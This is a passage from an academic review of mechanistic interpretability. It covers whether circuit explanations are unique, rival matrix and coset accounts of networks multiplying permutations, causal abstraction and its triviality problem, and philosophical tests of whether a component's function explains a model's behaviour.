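Two circuits about as accurate as his would agree on roughly 59.7% of examples even if their successes were unrelated. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The same correction undermines the Pythia figure. Average accuracy in those four models ranged from 88% to 96%. Two unrelated circuits with 88% accuracy would agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of examples, and two with 96% accuracy would agree on 92%. The reported range is almost exactly 79% to 92%. So the case for interchangeability depends on the transfer results, and the two studies may not conflict on this measure.

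Mahale's result doesn't show that his circuits use different mechanisms, either. A third of them had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits did little better than guessing, so those hardly count as explanations of the task. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy reached 95%, so the accurate circuits made their few mistakes on different examples. But two versions of one mechanism might also do that if they lacked different minor connections. Testing Mahale's accurate circuits for transfer and correcting the Pythia figures for chance would show how far the two studies disagree.

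### Checking every subset

Researchers can still test everything within a small enough group of components. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three small language models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). He chose 12 MLP neurons for each question and patched in their activations from a simpler question, such as who the main character is (Simba). This made the model favour the intermediate answer over the right one in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

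Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the model's preference alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only modestly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the line between modest and stronger preferences after seeing some of the data, but the pattern is plausible because a smaller change is enough to switch a weaker preference. Whether a group of neurons looks unique therefore depends partly on the question the model is asked.

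Sometimes only one identification passes a test. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined five models with GPT-2 small's architecture that differed only in their random seeds. It searched each model for pairs of heads that could carry the answer to the names task. A pair qualified if patching it at the last token made the model prefer the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. Of all the possible pairs, exactly one qualified in each model. In the original GPT-2 small, no pair qualified, and the smallest sufficient set had three heads.

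One example is enough to show that some pair of heads suffices, but showing that no smaller set suffices requires ruling out every smaller set. In larger models, He and colleagues needed about 1,000 interventions to rule out all single heads, and 100,000 to 300,000 to rule out all pairs. Showing that a set is unique likewise requires ruling out every alternative. A uniqueness claim also holds only for the standard used. When He and colleagues raised the threshold to 95%, some of the five models needed three heads.

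### Is uniqueness necessary?

Someone who wants an explanation only for prediction and control may not mind having several. Méloux and colleagues compare the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. For someone who only wants the model to favour "Simba", either of Yavuz's non-overlapping subsets would be enough.

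This reply works as long as the intended use resembles the tests. For example, a circuit's score for reproducing a behaviour doesn't show whether deleting the circuit would stop that behaviour.

Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, this still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. The pairs from He and colleagues show that the smallest sufficient set can be unique. But the three-edge circuit suggests that an extremely small circuit may leave out what the model normally does, so size is a poor criterion on its own.

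Results from toy networks also may not apply to language models. Among the toy networks, larger ones had more explanations, but those with more tasks had fewer. Language models are larger and have more tasks, so these results don't settle whether they would have more explanations or fewer. The newer studies show that one language model can contain many adequate circuits for a task, but not that it contains many adequate algorithms. The copying results suggest that different circuits can implement the same algorithm. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an account to cover all of a network's internal states, as full causal abstraction does.

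### Which claims survive?

Claims about effects remain true even when several identifications pass the same tests. If changing either of two separate groups of neurons can change an answer, then both groups can affect that answer.

When several identifications pass the same tests, a claim about one component's role still holds if they all agree on that role. Of the 24 interpretations of one circuit in the XOR network, half treated the middle neuron of the first hidden layer as a NOT-AND gate and half as a NOT-OR gate. In interchange tests on the whole network, twelve mappings passed, spread over four algorithms, and all twelve assigned that neuron A AND B or its negation. These tests settled the neuron's role, up to a choice of which value to call 1, without settling the algorithm. In a language model, researchers can compare only the rivals they have found, so agreement is weaker evidence.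 It is still some evidence that, in the Pythia models, the heads known for copying were concentrated among the edges common to all conditions.

The claim that only one identification is correct is false if another meets the same standard. Researchers can instead make a narrower claim, such as "this is the only pair of heads that passes this test", if they have checked the other pairs.

When several identifications pass the same tests, an explanatory claim may still hold if it relies only on a role they share. If they give different reasons for the output, those tests are no reason to prefer one over another.

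## Can different accounts of the same network both be true?

Méloux and colleagues found rival explanations of their XOR networks by using a computer to list the candidates. Rival explanations have also come from two separate research teams that studied the same kind of small network, trained on the same task, and published different algorithms for it. A third team then showed that many of both teams' observations were correct, but that neither team had fully explained how the networks work.

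### Combining shuffles

The networks had learned to multiply the elements of a group. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. The operation must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity.

The shuffles of a row of cards form a group. Suppose y swaps the first and third of four cards, and x reverses the row. The product xy means doing y and then x, which turns 1 2 3 4 into 3 2 1 4 and then into 4 1 2 3. Doing x first gives 2 3 4 1, so the order matters.

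The main experiments used S₅, the group of all 120 shuffles of five cards. Given two shuffles x and y, the network has to choose their product from 120 possible answers. It has one hidden layer, and its score for each answer z is

f(z) = c(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · max(0, lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y and replaces a negative total with 0. The result raises or lowers the score of each answer. Training sets all these numbers, and the trained networks answered correctly for nearly all of the 14,400 pairs of shuffles.

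### Matrices or cosets?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. In group theory, a representation ρ assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements: ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y). The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(xy).
3. For each possible answer z, calculate the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), which is the sum of its diagonal entries.

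The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when z = xy. For example, when adding hours on a 12-hour clock, ρ(h) can be the matrix that rotates the plane by 30h degrees, and the trace is then 2cos(30°·(x + y − z)). For x = 9 and y = 5, it reaches its maximum of 2 at z = 2, and is about 1.73 at z = 1 and z = 3.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, traces from just two irreducible representations of S₅ (ones that don't split into smaller representations) explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Replacing the scores with this approximation reduced the test loss by 70%. The weights for x, y and z consisted almost entirely of entries from the same two representations.

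Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the shuffles that leave the card in place 5 where it is. Doing the same extra shuffle before every member of a subgroup, or after every member, gives a coset. For example, the shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 2 form a coset. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of the odd numbers, which are a coset of the even numbers under addition.

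A neuron can use cosets to help check whether the combined shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place 1. Suppose y moves the card in place 5 to place k, and x moves the card in place k′ to place 1. The combined shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place 1 only if k = k′. If r(y) = 2k − 6 and l(x) = 6 − 2k′, the neuron's total is 2(k − k′), which is 0 when the places match. The neuron also outputs 0 when k is smaller than k′, because max(0, ·) turns negative totals into 0, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. If either neuron is active, the product doesn't move the card in place 5 to place 1, and the network can favour answers that don't move it there either. There are 25 pairs of starting and finishing places, and checking all of them identifies the product.

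Stander and colleagues trained 228 networks on S₅ and on S₆, the shuffles of six cards. In the vast majority of neurons, l and r were almost constant within each coset of some subgroup. Their interventions on the S₅ networks also fitted the account. Reversing the signs of both l and r left accuracy at 100%, whereas reversing only one reduced it to 0%. Replacing max(0, ·) with the absolute value lowered the loss, as expected if neurons detect any difference between k and k′.

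They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except for a representation that only records whether a shuffle is even or odd, where the matrices are the numbers 1 and −1. They think the scores resemble traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that xy and z share. For the larger of the two representations in Chughtai and colleagues' network, the trace is almost the same as this count, because it equals the number of cards that xy and z move to the same place, minus 1. A close match between scores and traces is therefore poor evidence for either account over the other.

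### An account that combines them

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed. They call a finite set of vectors a ρ-set if the matrices of a representation only rearrange the vectors, as rotating a tetrahedron rearranges its corners. The main example for S₅ consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, one for each card.

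They found that the neurons work in groups. All the neurons in a group share a vector a, and each one corresponds to a pair of vectors b and b′ from the ρ-set. Up to scaling, its weights are

l(x) = bᵀρ(x)a

r(y) = −aᵀρ(y)b′

u(z) = −bᵀρ(z)b′

These weights come from the entries of ρ, as the matrix account predicts, and are also constant on cosets. Since ρ(y) only rearranges the five vectors, ρ(y)b′ is always one of them, and r(y) can take at most five values. In the card example, the values were −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Wu and colleagues proved that a weight function has this form exactly when it combines entries of a single irreducible representation and is constant on cosets. The two earlier observations are therefore compatible and together describe an individual neuron's input weights.

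Adding up the 25 neurons in a group and rearranging gives

f(z) = tr(ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) K)

where tr is the trace and K is a matrix that depends on a and the ρ-set but not on x, y or z. If K were the identity matrix, this would equal the trace in Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm. They were right about the kind of quantity the network computes, but they treated the step with max(0, ·) as a black box and so couldn't say how neurons produce it. Stander and colleagues described what that step does in a single neuron. But they required only that l and r cancel in the right cases and that u be lower for some answers than for others. Many choices of weights meet those requirements without giving the right answers.

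The combined account also explains why networks learn one of S₅'s two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the one learned more often and 10 for the other, so a complete group takes 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

Theoretical work supports part of this account. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, studied a similar network that squares each total instead of applying max(0, ·). They proved that training almost surely leads each neuron to a single irreducible representation, with coefficient matrices of rank one, meaning that each matrix is a product of two vectors. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, regard the rank-one structure in their own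 analysis as essentially what Wu's team found. However, a matrix can have rank one without making the weights constant on cosets, so the proof supports the account's claim about matrices more than its claim about cosets.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

The surest way to establish a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. If researchers understand how the network works, they should be able to prove that it is accurate with less computation. Wu and colleagues wrote programs called verifiers, which take a network's weights and an explanation and calculate a minimum accuracy. This minimum has to be valid even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only lower it. A verifier works in four steps:

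1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above all others.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must get these right.

In a network built from ρ-sets, the score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the margin is the same for every pair of shuffles. One run of the idealised network is enough for step 2.

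Wu and colleagues tested 100 networks trained on S₅. The ρ-set verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every input. The team couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone, and a verifier based on cosets gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network.

The ρ-set verifier also gave 0% for roughly half the networks. When the researchers inspected these networks, they found that many did not fit the explanation. In some, the vector a differed between neurons that should have shared it, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Yet the weights of all 100 networks came from single representations and were constant on cosets, so both observations can be true of a network even when the combined explanation is false.

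A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation because it bounds the difference between the real and idealised networks over all inputs. A low guarantee is weaker evidence against an explanation, since a verifier can lose precision for unrelated reasons. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset verifier may have been too pessimistic. When the team repeated the earlier interventions on a network that the coset account couldn't describe, the results went in the same direction, so such results are weak evidence for the account.

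### When does a network implement an algorithm?

Whether the S₅ networks "really" multiply matrices also depends on what counts as implementing an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a general definition in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which consist of variables and rules for computing each variable from others.

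Their example comes from a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and has to judge whether the relation within each pair, same or different, is the same for both. If A₁ to A₄ stand for the pictures, an algorithm for this is:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise

Each line is an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal. An intervention overrides a gate, for instance by holding B₂ at 1 regardless of the values of A₃ and A₄.

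Let L be the network and H the algorithm. To compare them, we need a map τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, in the most general sense, if every intervention i that ω covers satisfies

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where "Run" gives the values of all the variables once the model has finished. For the left side, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. For the right side, we make the matching intervention on the algorithm and run that. The two results have to agree.

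*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. Constructive abstraction adds that requirement by giving each variable of the algorithm its own set of network variables, with no overlap between sets, and a rule for reading its value from them. Geiger and colleagues give a hand-built network in which h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁). These are equal only if x₁ = x₂, so B₁ corresponds to the pair and has the value 1 when h₁ = h₂. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), B₁ is 0, B₂ is 1 and the answer is 0. Setting h₁ and h₂ to 0, the values they have when the first two inputs match, changes the network's answer to 1, just as setting B₁ to 1 changes the algorithm's answer.

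Trained networks seldom divide up so neatly. In a network trained on this task, researchers found no separate sets of neurons for B₁ and B₂, but they found the two variables after rotating a layer's activations. Geiger and colleagues call such a reversible change of variables a translation. H is an abstraction under translation of L if H is a constructive abstraction of some translation of L. They propose that a network implements an algorithm when this relation holds, given some class of permitted translations.

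Under this definition, one network can implement several algorithms, which is often harmless. For example, a program that uses Adam also uses stochastic gradient descent, because Adam is a form of it. Both descriptions are true, but the first is more detailed.

Two descriptions that disagree about the intermediate steps are harder to accept together. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit with variables D₁ and D₂. As before, D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches. D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four inputs at once and then copies to the output. The circuit never separately checks whether A₃ = A₄, but B₂, the variable for that check, can still be recovered because it is 1 exactly when D₁ = D₂. With a suitable translation, the second circuit therefore implements the original algorithm, although many people would say it solves the task in a different way.

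### The triviality problem

Philosophers faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that simple theories of what it means to implement a program are too easy to satisfy. On such a theory, an object implements a program if its physical states can be mapped to the program's states so that the two sequences match. If a rock passes through states s₁, s₂ and s₃ while a program goes from P to Q and back to P, we can map s₁ and s₃ to P and s₂ to Q, so the rock implements that run of the program. David Chalmers replied that an object implements a program only if it divides into parts whose causal relations match those of the program, including what would have happened in other circumstances.

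Causal abstraction meets Chalmers's demand, but the problem comes back if any translation is allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
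- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions suggest why the result holds. If every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough mapping can identify the input from its activation and assign whatever value the algorithm's variable has for that input. When the researcher changes the variable, the mapping can convert the new value into an activation that makes the later layers produce the same output as the algorithm.

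Sutter and colleagues also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters on the names task from GPT-2 small, using an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names. With nonlinear mappings, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% at every size, even when the models' weights were random. Models with random weights can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the mapping must have supplied much of the ability.

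An algorithm that copies the first item before doing anything else was harder to fit, and stayed near 50% on the task with two pairs. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their mappings. Geiger and colleagues take the difficulty of finding such mappings as a sign of how contrived they are, but the results with random models show that some of these mappings are easy to find.

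Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. They argue that if a causal explanation only has to provide a way to control a system, even a contrived implementation is faultless, since it specifies how to produce every result the algorithm predicts. They also hold that not every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. Their position is consistent, but it makes "the network implements this algorithm" a much weaker claim than it sounds. With no limit on translations, the claim implies that certain elaborate interventions have certain effects, but not that any part of the network normally plays the role of one of the algorithm's variables.

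### Are linear maps strict enough?

The most common remedy is to permit only linear maps, usually rotations, on the assumption that networks encode concepts as directions. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after the model had learned the task, while the most complex nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout training. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they can't justify it formally.

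One objection to allowing only linear maps is that this may exclude real mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. No linear map can separate the two. They know of no similar case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

Linear maps can also fit algorithms that a model doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a model's choice between "is" and "are". Suppose its activation has two coordinates. The first, g, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and nothing later in the model depends on it. The second, n, makes the model write "are" if it is positive and "is" if it is negative. For "the man" the activation is (−1, −1), and for "the woman" it is (1, −1), so the model correctly writes "is" after both.

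We can also describe the activation with new coordinates, u₁ = g and u₂ = n − 2g. This is a reversible linear map. For "the man", u₁ = −1 and u₂ = 1. If we replace u₁ with its value for "the woman", which is 1, and convert back, the new n is u₂ + 2u₁ = 3, so the model writes "are". The subject's gender appears to control the verb's number only because the mapping links them.

*Parasite Features* proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. Under stricter conditions, a suitable rotation also exists. The illusion that Makelov and colleagues described is a special case in which the direction that separates the inputs has no downstream effect. *Parasite Features* also reports such a mapping from gender to verb number in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates.

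They found a more worrying case in Llama 3.1 8B, where the supposed mechanism was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. The same kind of mapping seemed to find this carried one in the model, since changing it could turn the answer from 91 to 81. But when the researchers removed both dimensions that the mapping used, the model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model might have compensated, as backup heads do. Still, the result is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on those dimensions to carry, so they probably fail Harding's condition that a system must use the information it represents. Changing the same information could also shift answers by amounts other than 10, which changing a carried one should not do.

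### New inputs and natural operations

Another remedy is to require that a mapping work on inputs that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their nonlinear mappings on names that hadn't appeared in training, accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues also treat prediction as central to explanation. For example, if a child solves the task with two pairs by comparing relations, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. They cite a study in which researchers used linear maps to locate variables in language models, and those variables helped predict whether the models would get unfamiliar versions of a task right.

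This test rules out more accounts when the new inputs differ more from the earlier ones. The mappings in *Parasite Features* worked on held-out sentences and sums of the same kind. If two inputs always have the same value in the tests and only one affects the output, an account based on the wrong one will pass until someone tests cases where the two differ. For the S₅ networks, new inputs can't separate the accounts, because every account predicts the right answer for all 14,400 pairs. Only evidence about the weights and the hidden layer can separate them.

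Another proposal is to permit only operations that are natural for the network. A rule against rewiring, for example, would exclude the circuit that computes the final answer in one step, because setting B₁ to 1 there requires both holding D₁ at 1 and rewiring D₂ to depend only on A₃ and A₄. But Geiger and colleagues point out that even after a rotation, which most researchers accept, interventions generally replace a network's functions instead of just setting a few neurons. They suggest asking whether an algorithm's variables are "native" to the way the system works, so that unfamiliar inputs will affect them in the right way. This seems the right question, but it isn't yet a test, because researchers would need to know a good deal about how the network works before they could apply it.

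*Parasite Features* offers a more practical check. The researchers moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space their mapping had found and recorded the output at each. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the carried one, the direction that separated the sums was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. This suggests that the model doesn't connect the two directions, although *Parasite Features* treats it as one sign among several.

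None of these limits determines how complex a mapping may be. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, and note that researchers who train probes never resolved the same dispute. The proofs of accuracy offer one way to weigh the two, because a complicated explanation takes longer to check. A mapping with a separate entry for each of the 14,400 pairs would probably take at least as long to check as running the network on all of them. But Wu and colleagues applied the method only to networks with one hidden layer, and it gave no useful guarantee for about half of them.

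## Does a component's function explain the model's behaviour?

A component's function may not explain its effects, even when researchers have established both. A cause has many properties, and some of them may have nothing to do with the effect. In GPT-2 small, for example, head 9.9 copies names, and its activity raises the score of the right answer, but it doesn't follow that the model gives the right answer because the head copies names.

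The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The pitch and loudness of her singing mattered, but the meaning of her words didn't, because the glass would have shattered even if the sounds had meant nothing. According to *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, Dretske concluded that meaning can explain what something does only if the meaning itself is causally relevant. Philosophers of mind have the same worry about beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes the problem as how something mental could cause behaviour in virtue of being mental. Similarly, copying might be causally irrelevant to head 9.9's effects, even though the head causes them.

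### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument gives a general reason to think that functions never matter. It relies on a principle that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* discusses, that no event has more than one sufficient cause at a time, setting aside special cases such as two bullets striking a victim at once. Kim aimed the argument at theories on which mental properties depend on physical ones but are distinct from them. For a head, it would run:

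1. The head's exact activity, meaning its attention weights and the vector it adds, is enough to produce the output, given the rest of the model.
2. Copying a name is not the same property as having that exact activity, since another head could copy the name with different numbers.
3. The output doesn't have two sufficient causes at once.
4. Therefore the copying plays no part in producing the output.

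If this argument rules out copying as an explanation of the output, it also rules out the head's exact activity. The voltages in the chip running the model are enough to produce the output too, and another chip could compute the same vector with different voltages. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore stop explaining outputs by activations.

In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo accepts that unrelated causes can exclude one another. A boy who yells just before the courthouse clock strikes doesn't make it strike, because the clock's works already guarantee that it will. But Yablo denies that a whole excludes its parts. If a pigeon pecks only at red, round patches, being red and round is enough for a patch to make it peck, and nobody would conclude that the redness was irrelevant. Being red is part of being red and round. Copying "Mary" is likewise part of the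 head's exact activity, because the head can't have that activity, in that model and on that prompt, without copying "Mary".

Yablo then asks which of the candidates fits the effect best. He says that x screens off y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. His proportionality principle is that c causes e only if

(i) no part of c screens c off from e, and

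(ii) c screens off from e everything that c is part of.

Suppose a pigeon that pecks at anything red pecks at a scarlet patch. It would also have pecked at a patch of another red, so redness screens off scarlet. It wouldn't have pecked at a blue patch, so having some colour doesn't screen off redness. Redness therefore satisfies both parts of the principle, while scarlet fails part (i).

Proportionality is too strict as a condition for truth. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), a post on James Woodward's work, reports a counterexample from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose Y depends on X, and Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. It is hard to deny that X's being 3 caused Y to be 6, even though 22 would have had the same effect. Woodward agrees and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. "The scarlet made the pigeon peck" is true but leaves out that other reds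 would have worked, whereas it is false that the pigeon will peck at any colour. Likewise, "the head's adding this exact vector caused the answer" can be true while leaving out the other vectors that would have produced the same answer.

*Crimson brain, red mind* argues that the mind is not related to the brain as red is to its shades. One reason is that shades of a colour exclude each other, since a surface can't be both scarlet and crimson all over, but the physical bases of a mental property need not. The comparison with colours is loose for models too, because two heads can copy a name at once. However, applying Yablo's principle to a head requires only the weaker claim that the head's exact activity includes copying.

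Woodward's own reply to Kim uses interventionism, a theory of causation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives a version in which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward, 2011) argues that exclusion arguments make mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. If we hold fixed the head's attention weights and its vector, we can't change whether it copies, so copying seems to have no effect of its own, which would support Kim. But we can't change whether the head copies without changing its exact activity, so holding that activity fixed makes the experiment impossible and doesn't show that copying has no effect.

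### Two tests for a head

These replies suggest two experiments. In a replacement test, which corresponds to (ii), researchers replace the head with something else that performs the same function. For a name mover, this could be a short program that finds the name with the most attention and raises that name's score by the usual amount. If the model's answers stay the same, the details of the head's weights didn't matter.

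In an alteration test, which corresponds to (i), researchers keep the head in place but change its function. They could edit its matrix so that it no longer copies, while keeping its attention pattern and the length of the vector it adds the same. If the model's answers don't change, it was enough for the head to be active, and the copying didn't matter.

Suppose that a simple model has to choose between two names, that the head attends to the right one, and that the rest of the model scores both equally. The results might be:

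| In the head's place | Answer when "Mary" is right | Answer when "John" is right |
|---|---|---|
| The original head | Mary | John |
| A program that copies the attended name | Mary | John |
| A part that always raises "Mary" | Mary | Mary |
| The head, edited to lower the attended name | John | Mary |

The part that always raises "Mary" gives the right answer on the first prompt without copying anything, so raising "Mary" is enough for that answer, wherever the name comes from. Raising "Mary" is only part of copying it, so by (i) the copying is not the best-fitting cause of that one answer. But the copying does explain why the answer changes when the names in the prompt change.

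In a similar example from Yablo, someone wins a game show because her beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. Their correctness explains the win better than her particular beliefs do, such as that salty snacks make people thirsty, because she would also have won if the questions had been different and she had known those answers. Similarly, "the model answers correctly because head 9.9 copies names" explains the model's success over a range of prompts better than it explains a single answer of "Mary".

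One existing result resembles a replacement test. GPT-2 small still does the names task well when backup heads replace the name movers, which suggests that the copying matters more than which heads do it. But the backup heads may differ from the name movers in other ways that help, so the test isn't clean. A better substitute would be one built to perform only the proposed function. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes work of this kind by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, who worked out the algorithm of a curve-detecting circuit in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 and reimplemented that algorithm from scratch in a new network.

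A function can still matter when a replacement test fails, because the program may copy names correctly but omit something else the head does. Alteration tests can mislead too, since the edited head may disrupt later layers in ways unrelated to copying. A useful control would be a second edit that changes the head's vector by the same amount but preserves the copying.

It would also be a mistake to expect a function to beat every rival cause. Once the head's vector is in the residual stream, the later layers would produce the same answer however the vector got there. The vector's presence therefore screens off the copying, much as any later stage of a process screens off an earlier one. Yablo uses the name "superproportionality" for the demand that a cause screen off every other candidate and that none screen it off, and he estimates how rarely anything would meet it. Suppose there are n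 candidates and that, for any two, each is as likely as not to screen off the other. The chance that a candidate survives comparison with one rival is then 1/4. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that no candidate survives them all is

(1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ

which is 56% for two candidates and 98% for five. Yablo concludes that a cause has to compete only with its own parts and with the wholes that contain it.

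### Parts and wholes

The head's copying is a cause of the model's answer, but it is part of the process by which the model completes the sentence. It can't cause that whole process, because causes and effects must be distinct. David Lewis pointed out that, for the same reason, a person's speaking a whole sentence can't cause her to speak the first half of it. Philosophers call a part's relevance to such a process constitutive.

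In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed mutual manipulability as a test of constitutive relevance. A part is relevant to what a system does if changing the part's activity changes the system's activity, and vice versa. The main example in Craver, Glennan and Povich's *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* is a small worm that backs up when touched on the head. If researchers disable a certain neuron, the worm doesn't back up, and if they tap its head, the neuron fires.

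In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter object that half of this test is impossible to carry out as Craver defined it. He required an intervention in Woodward's sense, which here must affect the part only by way of the whole. But nobody can change the whole without changing some part. For example, the leaves of a Mimosa plant fold when someone touches them, and the folding consists of a release of potassium ions, a drop in pressure inside certain cells and a collapse of their tissue. The touch affects both the folding and the cells directly, rather than affecting the cells through the folding. Strictly applied, the test would imply that no part is ever constitutively relevant to anything.

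Even if researchers relax the definition to allow such interventions, the folding and the cells might change together only because the touch affects both. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest looking at many different causes of the folding. If the folding were separate from the cells, researchers should eventually find a cause that changes it without changing the cells. Repeated failure to find one is indirect evidence that changes in the cells make up the folding.

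This check could also be useful for circuits. If a change to the prompt alters how a model chooses between names but leaves every head in the proposed circuit unchanged, the circuit can't be the whole mechanism.

Craver and his co-authors replied by dropping the idea of intervening on the whole. They describe the worm's response as a process with an input, the tap, and an output, the backward movement. A part is relevant if it lies causally between the two. For head 9.9, the matching experiments would test whether the head copies when the model completes a suitable prompt, whether preventing the copying impairs the answer, and whether making the head copy a name makes the model answer with that name.

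Craver and colleagues add that the part's activity must be of the same kind, and in overlapping ranges, in all these experiments. Brushing the worm's head makes a neuron fire faster. Extreme stimulation of that neuron can kill it, but no amount of brushing will. Under this condition, steering experiments that amplify a feature far beyond its usual strength do not count as evidence about normal processing.

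Passing these tests is enough to show that a part is relevant, but a relevant part can still fail them. For example, both kidneys are part of the mechanism that regulates the concentration of blood plasma, but someone who loses one can still regulate it because the other compensates. Attention heads with backups can fail an ablation test for the same reason.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that this reply turns constitutive explanation into ordinary causal explanation of the steps between input and output, and that it gives researchers no way to establish that a part is irrelevant. The first objection matters little for language models, because most researchers want a causal account of the steps from prompt to answer. The second matters more, because a circuit diagram leaves out most of a model's heads, and failed tests alone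 don't justify leaving them out.

### Two concepts of function

So far, "function" has meant what a component does for the model. Robert Cummins defended a similar definition in "Functional Analysis" (1975), where a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart's function is to pump because pumping contributes to the body's capacity to circulate blood. The main alternative defines a part's function as the effect for which selection favoured it in the past. Hearts also make a sound, but animals have hearts because hearts pumped, so pumping is the function and the sound is a by-product.

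Any component that contributes to something a network can do has a function in Cummins's sense, whether training produced it or a programmer wrote it by hand. Whether trained networks also have selected functions depends on what counts as selection. If copying names lowered the training error, that helps to explain why gradient descent gave an attention head weights that copy names. But natural selection requires a population whose members reproduce at different rates, and gradient descent involves no such population. The head therefore has no selected function on theories that require one, though it could have one on theories that count learning as selection. Even then, researchers would need evidence about training, because the finished weights don't show which of the head's effects lowered the error.

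A component can have a function in one sense and largely lack it in the other. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout produced GPT-2 small's backup heads. If so, training favoured these heads because they could take over from the regular heads, though they may contribute little to the answer while the regular heads are working. Conversely, the program in the replacement test contributes to the model's capacity but has no training history.

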